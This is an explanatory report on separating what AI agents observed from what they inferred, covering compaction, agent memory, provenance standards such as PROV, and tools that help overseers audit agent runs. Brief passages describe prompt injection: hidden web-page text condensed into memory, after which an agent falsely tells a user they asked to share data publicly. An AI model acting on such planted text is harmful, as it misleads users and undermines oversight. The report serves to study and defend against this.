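# Separating what an AI agent observed from what it inferred, so that overseers can check it

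## How a language-model agent comes to hold beliefs, and what its overseers see

A language-model agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly querying a language model and acting on the answers. The model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the runtime, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, such as searching a database, running a command or sending a payment, and returns the results to the model as text. Companies use such agents to write software and handle office work, often for long stretches without a person watching each step. An overseer, which may be a person or a separate program, must still judge whether the agent acted soundly. That judgment depends on what the agent believed and on what grounds.

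Here, a belief is any statement that the agent stores, asserts or acts on, whether or not the agent has inner experience. Some beliefs repeat what a tool or a user supplied, and others are conclusions that the model drew. To check a statement from a tool, an overseer looks up what the tool returned and considers how reliable the tool is. To check a conclusion, the overseer also needs the statements the model drew it from.

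### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the runtime executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another request.

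A language model retains nothing between queries except what it learned in training. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a bare language model as a stateless engine that maps a prompt to a response; continuity comes from the software that feeds earlier text back in. At its fortieth step, an agent has the results of its third step only if the fortieth prompt contains them. The model also has no direct contact with the outside world. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own"; it emits a structured request, and other code performs the operation.

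Because the runtime executes each call, it can give the overseer an event record, a log entry stating that a given tool or person returned given content at a given time. The model has no part in writing that entry and so cannot distort it. Codex also keeps requests and results apart in the prompt by making each tool output a separate item, with its own type label and an identifier that ties it to the request. Doubt therefore arises only after a result arrives, not about what the tool returned.

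### How observations and inferences run together

Inside the model the separation is weaker, because the labels are more text in the same sequence. Foster points out that an agent interprets a web page or an email with the same machinery it uses for its instructions, so there is "no structural distinction between an observation and a command". Foster is concerned with security, since an attacker can hide commands in a web page. But the point also applies to a tool result and the model's own earlier remarks about it, which appear in the prompt as neighbouring passages.

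Models can still tell what they generated from what they read while both are in context. In one experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to say whether they had generated a word or read it in the prompt. They recognised every word they had generated. Their mistakes were on words from the prompt, mostly ones they had misread in the first place. The task was easy, though, because the generated word was still in context, and in long tasks earlier text may no longer be.

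A model's context window limits how much text it can process in one query, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may fill it. The runtime then performs compaction, which replaces the accumulated history with something much shorter, often a summary written by a model. This replaces the labelled items with prose.

That prose is only partly a record of what happened. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts, the instructions that tell a model how to summarise, from widely used agent systems. Of these, 21 ask for decisions or next steps. Min and Chen then used an automatic judge to check 26,881 entries in 667 summaries from one system, OpenClaw, for a source in either a tool output or the previous summary. The judge found no source for 3.4% of the exact identifiers, 67.7% of the to-do items and 86.1% of the user requests listed as pending.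 It leaned towards finding no source, so these shares are upper limits.

Almost by definition, a plan has no source in a tool output, so the figure for to-do items would be harmless if the agent could still recognise them as plans. After compaction, it cannot. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and an output contradicted 3 more. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for, but the summary said only to send the list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note. However, Min and Chen found that unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% against 92.2%). An overseer can use a statement's source to decide how to check it, but the source does little to predict whether the statement is correct.

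Better models have not removed the problem. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts and interrupted each one partway. Twelve frontier models each summarised the history to about a tenth of its length, and the same agent continued from the summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some of the loss came from omitted information, but some summaries also presented an unresolved hypothesis as established, an error Chen and colleagues call premature commitment. This error appeared in 56.7% of the failures in which the agent stopped early and in 46.0% of those in which it ran out of steps. A tenfold cut is severe, and a smaller one may well do less damage.

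When an agent keeps memories between tasks, information is rewritten once more. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a model extracts the key facts from past conversations and each fact is stored as a separate entry. When a new question comes in, a search finds the entries most similar to it, and the runtime places them in the prompt. The model call that reads an entry may come weeks after the one that wrote it, and it has only the entry's wording as context.

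When a memory system rewrites a remark, it can change how certain the remark sounds. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, planted casual remarks that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, stored them as confident statements of fact in every trial, while a store that kept the original words never did. Kwon then gave several wordings of the claim, which was false, to five models that had to grant or refuse access. When the prompt stated flatly that Alice's clearance was admin, every model granted 81% of the requests. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0 and 40%. Attributing the flat claim to a user made almost no difference for four of the five models. The scenarios are artificial and the models are no longer the newest, but it is clear enough that the agents relied on how confident the entry sounded, which the memory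 system had determined.

Memory can also lose track of who made a claim. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a claim directly; in the other, the claim came only from another source, such as a tool, a third party or the assistant itself. They ran the histories through 49 combinations of memory-writing instructions and models. In 48 of these, some claims from other sources entered memory with more authority than their source allowed, and the remaining combination avoided the error only by storing none of them. On average, the combinations stored 26.0% of such claims and inflated the authority of 17.8%, or about two in three of those stored.

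How much is lost depends on the writer's instructions and on the format of the record. When Zhan and colleagues required the writer to keep the claim, 55.8% of cases ended in inflated authority. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement reduced this to 9.9%. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote the same qualification either as a labelled field for source or certainty or as a remark in parentheses, then compressed both versions heavily. On one model, the qualification survived in 30.3% of records with fields and 14.4% of those with parentheses; on another, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Kwon's hypothesis was that a compressor treats "(unconfirmed)" as phrasing and a field as content. The feature of the format that produced the advantage differed between the two models. Even on the better model, the labelled qualification was lost in over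 40% of cases, often together with the claim.

### What an overseer can see

Each compaction shortens the prompt, but a log kept outside the prompt can stay complete. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted agent service that keeps an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which a reader can reconstruct a whole run. Anthropic notes that messages that compaction removes from the context window can be recovered only if the system stored them.

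An overseer with such a log can establish what happened more easily than why the agent reached its conclusions. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the events of a run, the things that influenced its outcome, and the evidence that supports that outcome. They observe that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. A log lists events in chronological order, but it does not show which of forty earlier results the model used for a given conclusion, or whether that result was a good reason for it.

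Parts of the log may also be unreadable. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block. Its current compaction method returns another encrypted item, which carries forward the model's understanding of the conversation. A person reading that log can read the tool results but only a summary of the model's reasoning about them.

A supervisor can follow one agent in detail but not hundreds, and Foster concludes that human attention becomes the scarce resource. For each consequential action, an overseer needs the few statements the action is based on, each marked as returned by a tool or inferred by the model.

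### A payment that rests on a wrong entry

Suppose a company's agent has to decide whether to pay an invoice from a supplier, Harlow, into bank account 7731. It queries a registry of accounts, which returns "account 7731 belongs to Harlow" (observation O1), and the order database, which returns a delivery note (O3). Assuming that the registry is right (assumption A1), the agent infers that the account is Harlow's (inference I1). Assuming that delivery notes are genuine (A3), it infers that the goods arrived (I2). From I1 and I2 it infers that the invoice may be paid (I3). The labels O2 and A2 are reserved for evidence the agent does not yet have.

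Before the payment goes out, the registry's operator writes that the entry was wrong.

| Label | Statement | Rests on | After the operator's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | The registry tool returned "account 7731 belongs to Harlow" | Event record | Stays |
| O3 | The order database returned a delivery note | Event record | Stays |
| A1 | The registry is right | Taken as true without proof | Fails |
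| A3 | Delivery notes are genuine | Taken as true without proof | Stays |
| I1 | The account is Harlow's | O1 and A1 | Should go |
| I2 | The goods arrived | O3 and A3 | Should stay |
| I3 | The invoice may be paid | I1 and I2 | Should go |

O1 remains true as an event, because the tool did return those words. But A1 fails, so I1 loses its support. I3 depends on I1, so it loses its support too, even though the operator's message never mentioned an invoice. I2 should stay, because the delivery note had nothing to do with the registry. Retraction means giving up a conclusion because its support has gone, whether or not the conclusion is false. The company may well owe Harlow the money, but the agent no longer has grounds for sending it to account 7731.

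Cruder remedies would lose useful information. If the agent deleted O1, an overseer could no longer see why the agent had approved the payment. If it discarded everything it had concluded about the invoice, it would also lose I2 and have to check the delivery again.

Now suppose that the agent's memory holds only the line "Harlow invoice approved, account verified, goods received". That line isn't linked to a registry entry, so the agent can receive the operator's message, and even store it, without withdrawing the approval. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in software publishing, where a record that a library passed its checks outlives the signing key that the result depended on.

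The example raises two questions. The first is whether the runtime and the model can record O1, A1 and I1 separately, along with the links between them, in a form that an overseer can read. The second is whether the agent drops I1 and I3 and keeps I2 when A1 fails. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, because an agent could ignore a perfect record, or drop the right conclusions without recording why.

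Both questions are older than language models. Truth maintenance systems, developed in the 1970s, store each conclusion with its reasons and withdraw it when those reasons no longer hold. The theory of belief revision sets out conditions for changing beliefs rationally. Provenance standards, especially PROV from the World Wide Web Consortium, provide a common vocabulary for recording where a piece of data came from and what process produced it.

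## What counts as an observation and what counts as an inference

In the Harlow example, "the registry tool returned 'account 7731 belongs to Harlow'" is clearly an observation, and "the account is Harlow's" is clearly an inference. Many statements an agent stores are harder to classify. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a memory design that gives each stored statement one of nine roles according to its origin. Six kinds are enough for most purposes.

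| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed event | Something the runtime did or received | The runtime queried the registry and got a reply |
| Attributed report | A claim by a named source, with the name attached | According to the registry, account 7731 belongs to Harlow |
| Deterministic derivation | The output of ordinary code run on recorded inputs | The items on the invoice add up to its total |
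| Model inference | A conclusion the model drew from other statements | The account is Harlow's (I1) |
| Hypothesis | A possibility the agent has not accepted | The registry entry may be out of date |
| Material from training alone | A statement with no source in the agent's run | Suppliers often change banks after a merger |

O1, the registry's reply, combines an observed event (the runtime received a reply) with an attributed report (the reply contained a claim). Both count as observations because they only repeat the event record. If the agent drops the words "according to the registry", it assumes that the registry is right, and the report becomes an inference.

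A deterministic derivation is easier to check than a model's inference, because an overseer can rerun the code on the same inputs and should get the same result. That result can still be wrong if the inputs are wrong, such as when the code correctly adds up incorrect prices.

An agent is only considering a hypothesis, whereas it already relies on an assumption such as A1. The premature commitment that Chen and colleagues found in compaction summaries is a failure to preserve this difference.

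Material from training has no event record to support it. It may well be correct, and a model may be more reliable than many websites on general banking practice, but an overseer has to check the material against something outside the run. It also changes when a company replaces the model, whereas He and Yu point out that the claims an agent has accepted into its record stay the same.

### Three questions about one statement

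An overseer who doubts an agent's statement may want to know whether the tool returned the text the agent reports, whether that text contains the claim the agent attributes to it, or whether the claim is true. A note such as "verified in the registry" doesn't show which of these the agent checked.

The answers can differ. For O1, the registry returned the text, and the text named Harlow as the owner, but the claim was wrong. Now suppose the delivery note contained only the words "dispatched 4 March" and the agent recorded that the goods had arrived. The order database returned the note, and the goods may have arrived, but the note contains no such claim.

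Each question also needs its own evidence. The event record shows what the tool returned. Reading the text is usually enough to establish what it claims, though an ambiguous contract may call for judgement. Whether the claim is true depends on the world and on how reliable the source is, which no log of the agent's run can settle. He and Yu make the same separation in their formal definitions. A statement can be in the store, carry a valid signature and satisfy every rule about evidence without being true, and a lack of recorded support does not make a statement false. Signed tool receipts, which make an event record hard to forge, therefore help only to establish what the tool returned.

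### Five hard cases

If a tool prints 4,000 lines of test results and a model condenses them to "all tests passed", the summary is an inference, even if it is correct. If ordinary code counts the failures and prints zero, the count is a deterministic derivation. An exact excerpt is an observation, but only that the output contains those words. A line reading "0 failures" may refer to only one of twelve modules, so an overseer needs the full output to judge whether the excerpt represents it.

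Agents that operate a computer through its screen often have only a screenshot to work from. The event record contains the screenshot. Anything the model writes about it, even "the status field reads Paid", is an interpretation. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test for models that process images and video, classifies the errors models make when the visual evidence cannot answer a question. In a hallucinated premise, the model asserts a fact that the evidence does not support, such as a ball bouncing off a wall at a stated second when no ball moves in the video. In an invalid inference, the conclusion does not follow from the model's stated premises, whether or not they are true. If a record labels the model's reading of a screen as an observation, an overseer may check the reasoning carefully without questioning the premise. The agent can avoid this problem when a tool can return the field's text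 directly.

A report from another agent can be mistaken for an observation because it can arrive through the same channel as a database result. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) give the example of a tool that passes a task to a second language model and returns that model's opinion of the risk. The runtime records "High risk" as a tool result. They use the term semantic laundering for cases like this, where a weakly supported statement is treated as an observation because it crossed a trusted interface, without any added evidence. They propose that developers declare a class for every tool. Observer tools, such as sensors and database queries, return the state of the world. Computation tools transform existing observations by fixed steps. Generator tools contain a language model, and their output never counts as an observation.

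In the terms used here, the runtime observed that the second model answered "High risk", and the record only has to attribute the answer to that model. Romanchuk and Bondar go further and argue that neither a stronger model nor a model acting as judge can remove the circularity, because one model's statement would still be the support for another's. They present this as a theorem, but much of it follows from their definitions, under which only new observations or externally validated rules of inference can add support. In practice, an overseer who has measured how often a second model is right does learn something from its answer. Declaring a class for each tool also leaves a gap, because a database query counts as an observer even when another agent wrote the row it returns.

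*WorldLines* (Zhang, Su et al., 2026) presents ObsMem, a memory system for household robots that labels individual entries instead of tools. If the robot puts a laptop on the sofa, ObsMem labels the location as observed. If Bob tells the robot that the laptop is there, ObsMem labels his remark as reported and treats the location as less certain.

An agent's own old note can also be mistaken for an observation. When the agent opens the file, the runtime logs a tool call that returned text, but the agent wrote that text itself. If the note recorded an inference, it is still an inference, and rereading it adds no support. If the note accurately copied a tool result, it is an old observation, and the agent must assume that nothing has changed since then to act on it. ObsMem uses fixed rules to track how observations age. A state that the robot saw directly stays "fresh" until something happens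 that could have altered it. It then becomes "stale" or, after enough such events, "uncertain", while conflicting evidence makes it "contradicted". When Zhang and colleagues stopped the system from retrieving these labels, its score fell from 0.278 to zero on questions about things that were hidden from the robot until it later observed them. There were only six such questions, so this is weak evidence.

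A field named "observation" may contain inferences. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's memory into four stores and uses the word "observation" for summaries synthesised from several stored facts. One example is "Alice is a software engineer at Google specializing in machine learning", which would count as an inference in this report.

Suppose the agent searches a fraud database for account 7731 and gets an empty list. "The search returned no entries" is an observation, but "Nobody has reported this account for fraud" is an inference that assumes the database is complete and the agent typed the number correctly. In He and Yu's design, a claim without qualifying support in the record has the status "unknown", not "false". The design also has a separate status for erased or lost evidence, and a flag for evidence that exists but that the current reader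 is not allowed to see. An agent could get an empty list in any of these cases. The event record should keep the query along with the result, because nobody can interpret an empty result without knowing what the agent searched for.

### Source monitoring in human memory

People face a similar problem with their own memories. The framework in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) for how people judge where a memory came from starts from the idea that a memory usually has no label identifying its source. People work out the source from the memory's features, as Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell explain in their encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*. Memories of real events tend to include more detail about sights, places and times, while memories of imagined events include more traces of the mental effort that produced them. In an example from *Monitoring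 what is real*, a study of such judgments, someone remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and so attributes it to the radio. Judging whether a memory came from outside or from one's own mind is called reality monitoring.

These cues overlap, so people make mistakes. In a 1973 experiment that Johnson and Mitchell describe, people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor. Many later remembered hearing that he had broken it. They had made a reasonable inference while listening and then remembered it as part of the sentence, much as the agent above turned "dispatched" into "arrived". People can also check a memory more deliberately, for instance by recalling that a friend they remember seeing at a party was out of town that day. They are more likely to do this when a mistake would have serious consequences.

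Unlike human memory, an agent's runtime can be designed to label information with its source when it arrives, before a model has interpreted it.

### MemIR: only supported claims count as facts

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, apply the framework to a memory system called MemIR. It first divides past conversations into verbatim passages, called spans. A language model then extracts cues, such as names and dates, which help with searching, and writes claims, which are short factual sentences. Only claims count as facts. Every cue or claim x must satisfy the condition

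∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

where S is the set of all spans and sup(x) is the set of spans that support x. In other words, each item must cite at least one passage and may cite nothing but passages. When a search finds a span or a cue, MemIR retrieves the claims linked to it and discards the hit if there are none. The model that answers the question receives each claim together with its passages, and has instructions to reply "insufficient evidence" when they do not contain the answer.

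Jin and colleagues tested MemIR on two sets of questions about long conversations. LoCoMo has 1,540 questions about 10 dialogues, and BEAM-100K has 400 questions about 20 dialogues of about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) each. All systems in the comparison used GPT-4.1-mini. A language model graded the answers, and the scores below are out of 100.

| Questions | MemIR | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
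| LoCoMo, single-hop (one fact) | 89.5 | 87.4 |
| LoCoMo, multi-hop (several facts combined) | 70.2 | 74.8 |
| LoCoMo, temporal | 84.6 | 80.7 |
| LoCoMo, open-domain | 61.9 | 60.4 |
| BEAM-100K, average of ten categories | 48.3 | 40.7 |
| BEAM-100K, abstention | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| BEAM-100K, contradiction resolution | 32.3 | 20.6 |

MemIR's largest gains on BEAM-100K were in recognising that the conversation contains no answer and in resolving contradictions, where separating evidence from conclusions ought to help most. Its scores in both categories are still low. MemIR also trailed on multi-hop questions, and Jin and colleagues conclude that it organises evidence better but leaves the reasoning to the model that reads it.

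They also removed four parts of the system one at a time. Without claims, the model had to derive facts from raw passages and tended to confuse a relevant passage with a valid fact. Without cues, it had more trouble keeping people and dates straight. Without the step that leads from search hits to claims, unsupported material could reach the answer. Without the bundles that hold a claim and its passages together, claims were separated from their evidence. These experiments measured the quality of the answers, but not whether the claims matched their passages, which an overseer would need to know.

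By the definitions used here, MemIR's spans are observations and its claims are inferences, since a model wrote them. The support condition guarantees that a claim cites a real passage, but not that the passage justifies it. MemIR also instructs the model to avoid wording such as "said" or "asked" in claims and to write the underlying fact instead. "Bob said the laptop is on the sofa" would become "the laptop is on the sofa", which removes the distinction that ObsMem preserves. An overseer can recover it only by opening the linked passage.

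### A rule against promoting unverified statements

He and Yu want to prevent a more dangerous version of the same change. In their example, an agent reads a web page containing hidden text claiming that the user likes to share data publicly. A background process condenses the text into the user's profile. In a later session, the agent retrieves the profile and tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

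Their design sorts the nine roles into three groups:

- Grounded roles are observed events and attributed reports.
- Derived roles are deterministic derivations, interpretations of memory and recorded beliefs.
- Unverified roles are material from the model's training, unverified search results, probabilistic interpretations and hypotheses.

When the system creates a new statement from existing ones, the new statement cannot have a grounded role if any statement it depends on is unverified. A model's guess may become a labelled hypothesis, but rewriting it cannot turn it into something the agent observed or the user said. The older statement stays in the record unchanged. A grounded statement that depends on no earlier statement must pass a check of its origin. For a direct observation, the check covers the device, the path the data took, the content and the time. For a report, it covers the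 sender, the channel and the exact message, though even an authenticated message can establish only that someone reported something.

The rule's formula applies only to the statements that a new statement directly depends on. An unverified statement could contribute to an interpretation of memory, which has a derived role, and the formula alone would not stop that interpretation from becoming a report at the next step. He and Yu also word the ban more broadly, to cover anything of unverified origin. To enforce that version, a system has to trace each statement back to its original sources.

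They tested the design on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19, the agent was about to make an unsafe statement, and in the other five its statement had proper support. A simple rule that treated all stored text as fit to assert released all 19 unsafe statements. A second rule, which checked only source tags, released 18. The full design released none without qualification. It blocked 17 and, in the other two cases, reported that the records conflicted. All three rules released the five supported statements.

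The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Only four of the unsafe cases involve a statement of unverified origin: a belief from the model's training, text from an untrusted web page, a simulation log and an invented summary. The other fifteen involve problems such as expired permissions, access rights, later corrections and several records that share one source. A source tag could not have caught most of those. He and Yu wrote both the rules and the cases, and the program received the cases as structured data instead of ordinary language. The test used no language model, and the program did not include the origin checks. As they acknowledge, the suite confirms that the code follows its rules and does not evaluate a working agent. In a working agent, something must first extract each claim from free text and give it the right role.

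### The objection that all observation involves theory

Philosophers of science such as Norwood Russell Hanson and Thomas Kuhn have argued that observation is theory-laden: what people observe depends partly on the concepts and expectations they bring to it. An astronomer who records a planet's position relies on a theory of how the telescope works. O1 likewise relies on the registry's designers, who decided what counts as an account and what it means for one to belong to a company. A registry with a single owner field, for example, cannot return joint ownership. Romanchuk and Bondar argue similarly that an agent always has access to the world through some instrument or procedure, which may break the connection between a statement and the facts. On this view, O1 and I1 differ only in degree.

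That may be so, but the difference in degree is large. To accept O1, an overseer must trust that the runtime called the registry and stored the reply correctly. To accept I3, that the invoice may be paid, the overseer must also accept the assumptions about the registry and the delivery note, and agree that ownership of the account and receipt of the goods are enough to justify payment. Two overseers who disagree about the registry's reliability can still agree on what it returned, and they can use that reply to investigate their disagreement. An observation is useful in this way as long as it doesn't depend on the theory in dispute, even if it depends on other theories.

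The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of observations. An agent that looked only for evidence in favour of paying Harlow could produce a log that is misleading overall even though every entry is accurate. Overseers could not detect this from the labels on the entries, but they might from the list of queries.

### Who assigns the labels

Labeling statements as observations or inferences is of little use if the model that draws the inferences also assigns the labels. In the second experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, models worked through a whole block of word pairs before identifying which words they had read and which they had produced. Six open-weight models gave the right source for 66% of the words they had read and 48% of their own. Without feedback on their answers, they scored 76% and 38%, and most of them could barely tell the two sources apart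 and tended to attribute words to the prompt. One version of Gemma 3 attributed all of its own words to the prompt in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did much better. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether an individual answer was right.

For an overseer, this error is worse than the reverse, because it presents inferences as observations. The figures may not apply to agents, since the task used single words and tool outputs are longer and more distinctive. Stronger models may also do better, although *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that no frontier model it tested could accurately report which outside information had influenced its answers.

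It is safer to have ordinary software assign the label wherever it can. If the agent presents a statement as a copy of a tool's output, software can compare it with the log entry character by character and label it an inference unless the two match. MemIR's instructions require exact copies of words in the cited passage only for the names it uses as search cues. Its claims are paraphrases, so software can't verify them this way. ObsMem also uses a fixed rule to decide whether the robot witnessed an event, but the simulator supplies the information about what the robot could see. Zhang and colleagues note that a real robot would have to get this information from its perception software.

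Treating everything else as an inference would give overseers more statements to check, because even a harmless rewording of O1, such as "The registry lists Harlow as the owner of account 7731", would carry the same label as a guess. But a model could no longer turn a conclusion into an observation just by wording it confidently. It could still do so by writing the conclusion to a file and reading it back, since the text would then match a tool's output exactly. To prevent that, the record must include who or what originally wrote the text that a tool returns.

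## Recording where a statement came from

Before language-model agents existed, people who published documents and data on the web already needed to record who created them and where they came from. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published the PROV standard for such records.

### The PROV standard

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the data model of the standard, describes provenance with three types of thing. An entity is anything whose history someone wants to describe, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It may be a person, an organisation or running software, so PROV's agents include more than AI agents, such as the registry in the Harlow example.

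In PROV, each entity has some fixed aspects. If any of these change, PROV treats the old and new versions as two entities, so the registry's entry for account 7731 before its correction is a different entity from the corrected entry.

Four relations do most of the work:

| Relation | Meaning | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| used(a, e) | Activity a began to use entity e | A model call used O1, the registry's reply |
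| wasGeneratedBy(e, a) | Activity a produced entity e | The registry query produced O1 |
| wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1) | Someone or something made e2 by transforming, updating or building on e1 | The model built I1, "the account is Harlow's", on O1 |
| wasAttributedTo(e, g) | Agent g bears responsibility for entity e | The registry is responsible for O1, the model for I1 |

W3C also defines a notation for writing these relations down. The payment example looks like this, where "ex:" marks names invented for the example:

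```
agent(ex:registry, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(ex:orders,   [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(ex:model,    [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])

entity(ex:O1, [ ex:text="account 7731 belongs to Harlow" ])
activity(ex:registryQuery)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:O1, ex:registryQuery)
wasAttributedTo(ex:O1, ex:registry)

entity(ex:O3, [ ex:text="delivery note" ])
activity(ex:orderQuery)
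wasGeneratedBy(ex:O3, ex:orderQuery)
wasAttributedTo(ex:O3, ex:orders)

entity(ex:I1, [ ex:text="the account is Harlow's" ])
activity(ex:modelCall1)
used(ex:modelCall1, ex:O1)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:I1, ex:modelCall1)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:I1, ex:O1)
wasAttributedTo(ex:I1, ex:model)

entity(ex:I2, [ ex:text="the goods arrived" ])
activity(ex:modelCall2)
used(ex:modelCall2, ex:O3)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:I2, ex:modelCall2)
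wasDerivedFrom(ex:I2, ex:O3)
wasAttributedTo(ex:I2, ex:model)

entity(ex:I3, [ ex:text="the invoice may be paid" ])
activity(ex:modelCall3)
used(ex:modelCall3, ex:I1)
used(ex:modelCall3, ex:I2)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:I3, ex:modelCall3)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:I3, ex:I1)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:I3, ex:I2)
wasAttributedTo(ex:I3, ex:model)
```

An overseer who doubts I3 can follow the lines back to I1 and I2, then to O1 and O3, and finally to the two queries. The attributions show which text came from the databases and which came from the model. PROV also has a type of derivation called quotation, for text copied from an earlier entity. A runtime that has matched a statement against the log, character by character, could mark it as a quotation.

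The same kind of record shows when something the agent read from a file was its own earlier conclusion, because it includes the activity that wrote the file and traces the content to the model. This works only if the runtime records every write, including those made by scripts the agent runs.

The example omits assumption A1, that the registry is right. PROV could include it, since an idea can be an entity, but the standard has no type for assumptions. A designer would have to add one, and the runtime cannot detect which assumptions the model made.

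PROV also has a relation for invalidation, but it means that an entity has ceased to exist, expired or changed. When the operator corrects the registry, the old entry is invalidated in this sense. O1 is not, because the text of the reply still exists, and neither is I1. PROV has no built-in way to record that the agent should stop relying on I1 even though I1 still exists.

PROV lets a designer group lines of a provenance record into a named bundle. The bundle is itself an entity and can have an author, so the record can also show what produced those lines. In the payment example, the runtime can confirm the queries and the model calls, but the claim that I1 derives from O1 would normally come from the model. Separate bundles would let an overseer see which lines depend on what the model reported.

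### Extensions for AI agents

PROV predates language-model agents and has no terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them as special cases of PROV's own types. Tool runs and model calls become activities, and prompts and responses become entities. Each model call uses a prompt and a description of the model, including its name, provider and settings, and generates a response. The record attributes the response to the AI agent.

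Flowcept, an open-source system for recording scientific workflows, implements these types. A programmer adds one line above the code of each tool and sends model calls through a wrapper. Ordinary software then records the inputs and outputs.

One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, a physics simulation predicts the effects of the possible settings, an analysis program scores them, and GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice feeds into the next decision, so one mistake could affect the rest of a print with thousands of layers. Someone who notices a strange choice at layer 2 can retrieve the prompt and response behind it, trace the inputs back to the sensor data, and list the later decisions the choice influenced.

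Souza and colleagues demonstrated five such queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They did not measure how often the queries lead to the true cause of an error. The query for the reasoning behind a decision returns the model's response, which is only the model's account of its reasons.

Even a simple record of which files an agent used can reveal mistakes that are not visible in its answers. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions to answer using a chemistry simulator. The simulator saved a full report to a file, and agents could also request a second file that gave selected values to more digits. When they had to open the report themselves, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42 to 60% of runs and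 usually answered from the second file.

Both files contained the same result, but the GPT models often cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. In one run, a pH of 2.75065 became 2.750, although the correct option was 2.751. With the simulation held fixed, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points when it had to open the report itself. When the researchers told the agents to answer from the report, the agents almost always read it, and those that saw the correct value chose the right option about 99% of the time. Telling them to round correctly did not help. An overseer who saw only the answers might have mistaken these failures for errors in the chemistry.

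### Production is not support

The PROV lines for the payment are simpler than those from a real run, because they give each inference its own model call and list only the relevant inputs. In practice, one prompt may contain O1, O3 and forty other results, and the runtime can record only that the model call used all of them, not which ones mattered.

W3C illustrates this problem with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a painting, but few people would say that the painting derives from that paint. A derivation therefore requires use followed by generation, and the thing used must also have influenced the result. PROV does not specify how to establish that influence, so someone has to decide whether it exists before writing "wasDerivedFrom".

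A record can correctly show that the model derived one statement from another even when the inference is bad. Suppose the registry had returned "account 7731 belongs to Harlow Catering", a different company from the supplier, and the model had overlooked the word "Catering". The model would still have read O1 and built I1 on it, so the record would contain the same relations. An overseer could learn from them that the model produced I1 after reading O1, but would have to read both statements to discover that O1 does not support I1.

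Wang and colleagues' survey of evidence tracing centers on this distinction. It defines nine relations for agent records and groups them by the evidence that establishes them.

| What the relation concerns | Relations | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | use, generate, update | Read the runtime's log; updates may need a judgement if the memory store keeps no versions |
| Content | derive | Check whether one text is a transformation of the other |
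| Cause | trigger, depend on | Rerun the step with the input changed or removed, unless the software itself started the step in response to an event |
| Support | support, contradict, invalidate | Compare the two texts; for invalidation, also check which source has authority and when |

PROV has at least a weak equivalent for seven of the nine. The other two, "support" and "contradict", have none because they compare what two statements mean, while PROV describes how things came about. Wang and colleagues also redefine invalidation so that it can mark a surviving record as no longer usable, which is what I1 needs.

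They recommend recording how each link came to exist. The runtime may have logged it, a person or model may have judged it afterwards, or the agent may have declared it. Declared links are the least reliable, since an agent can cite a passage that it did not use or that does not support its claim. A single accuracy score for a record that mixes all three would be misleading.

No level of detail in a log can show that O1 supports I1 or that I1 depended on O1. Wang and colleagues advise companies that want to audit their agents to spend money on the ability to replay runs with changed inputs, and on a procedure for people to judge whether evidence supports a claim, rather than on more detailed logging.

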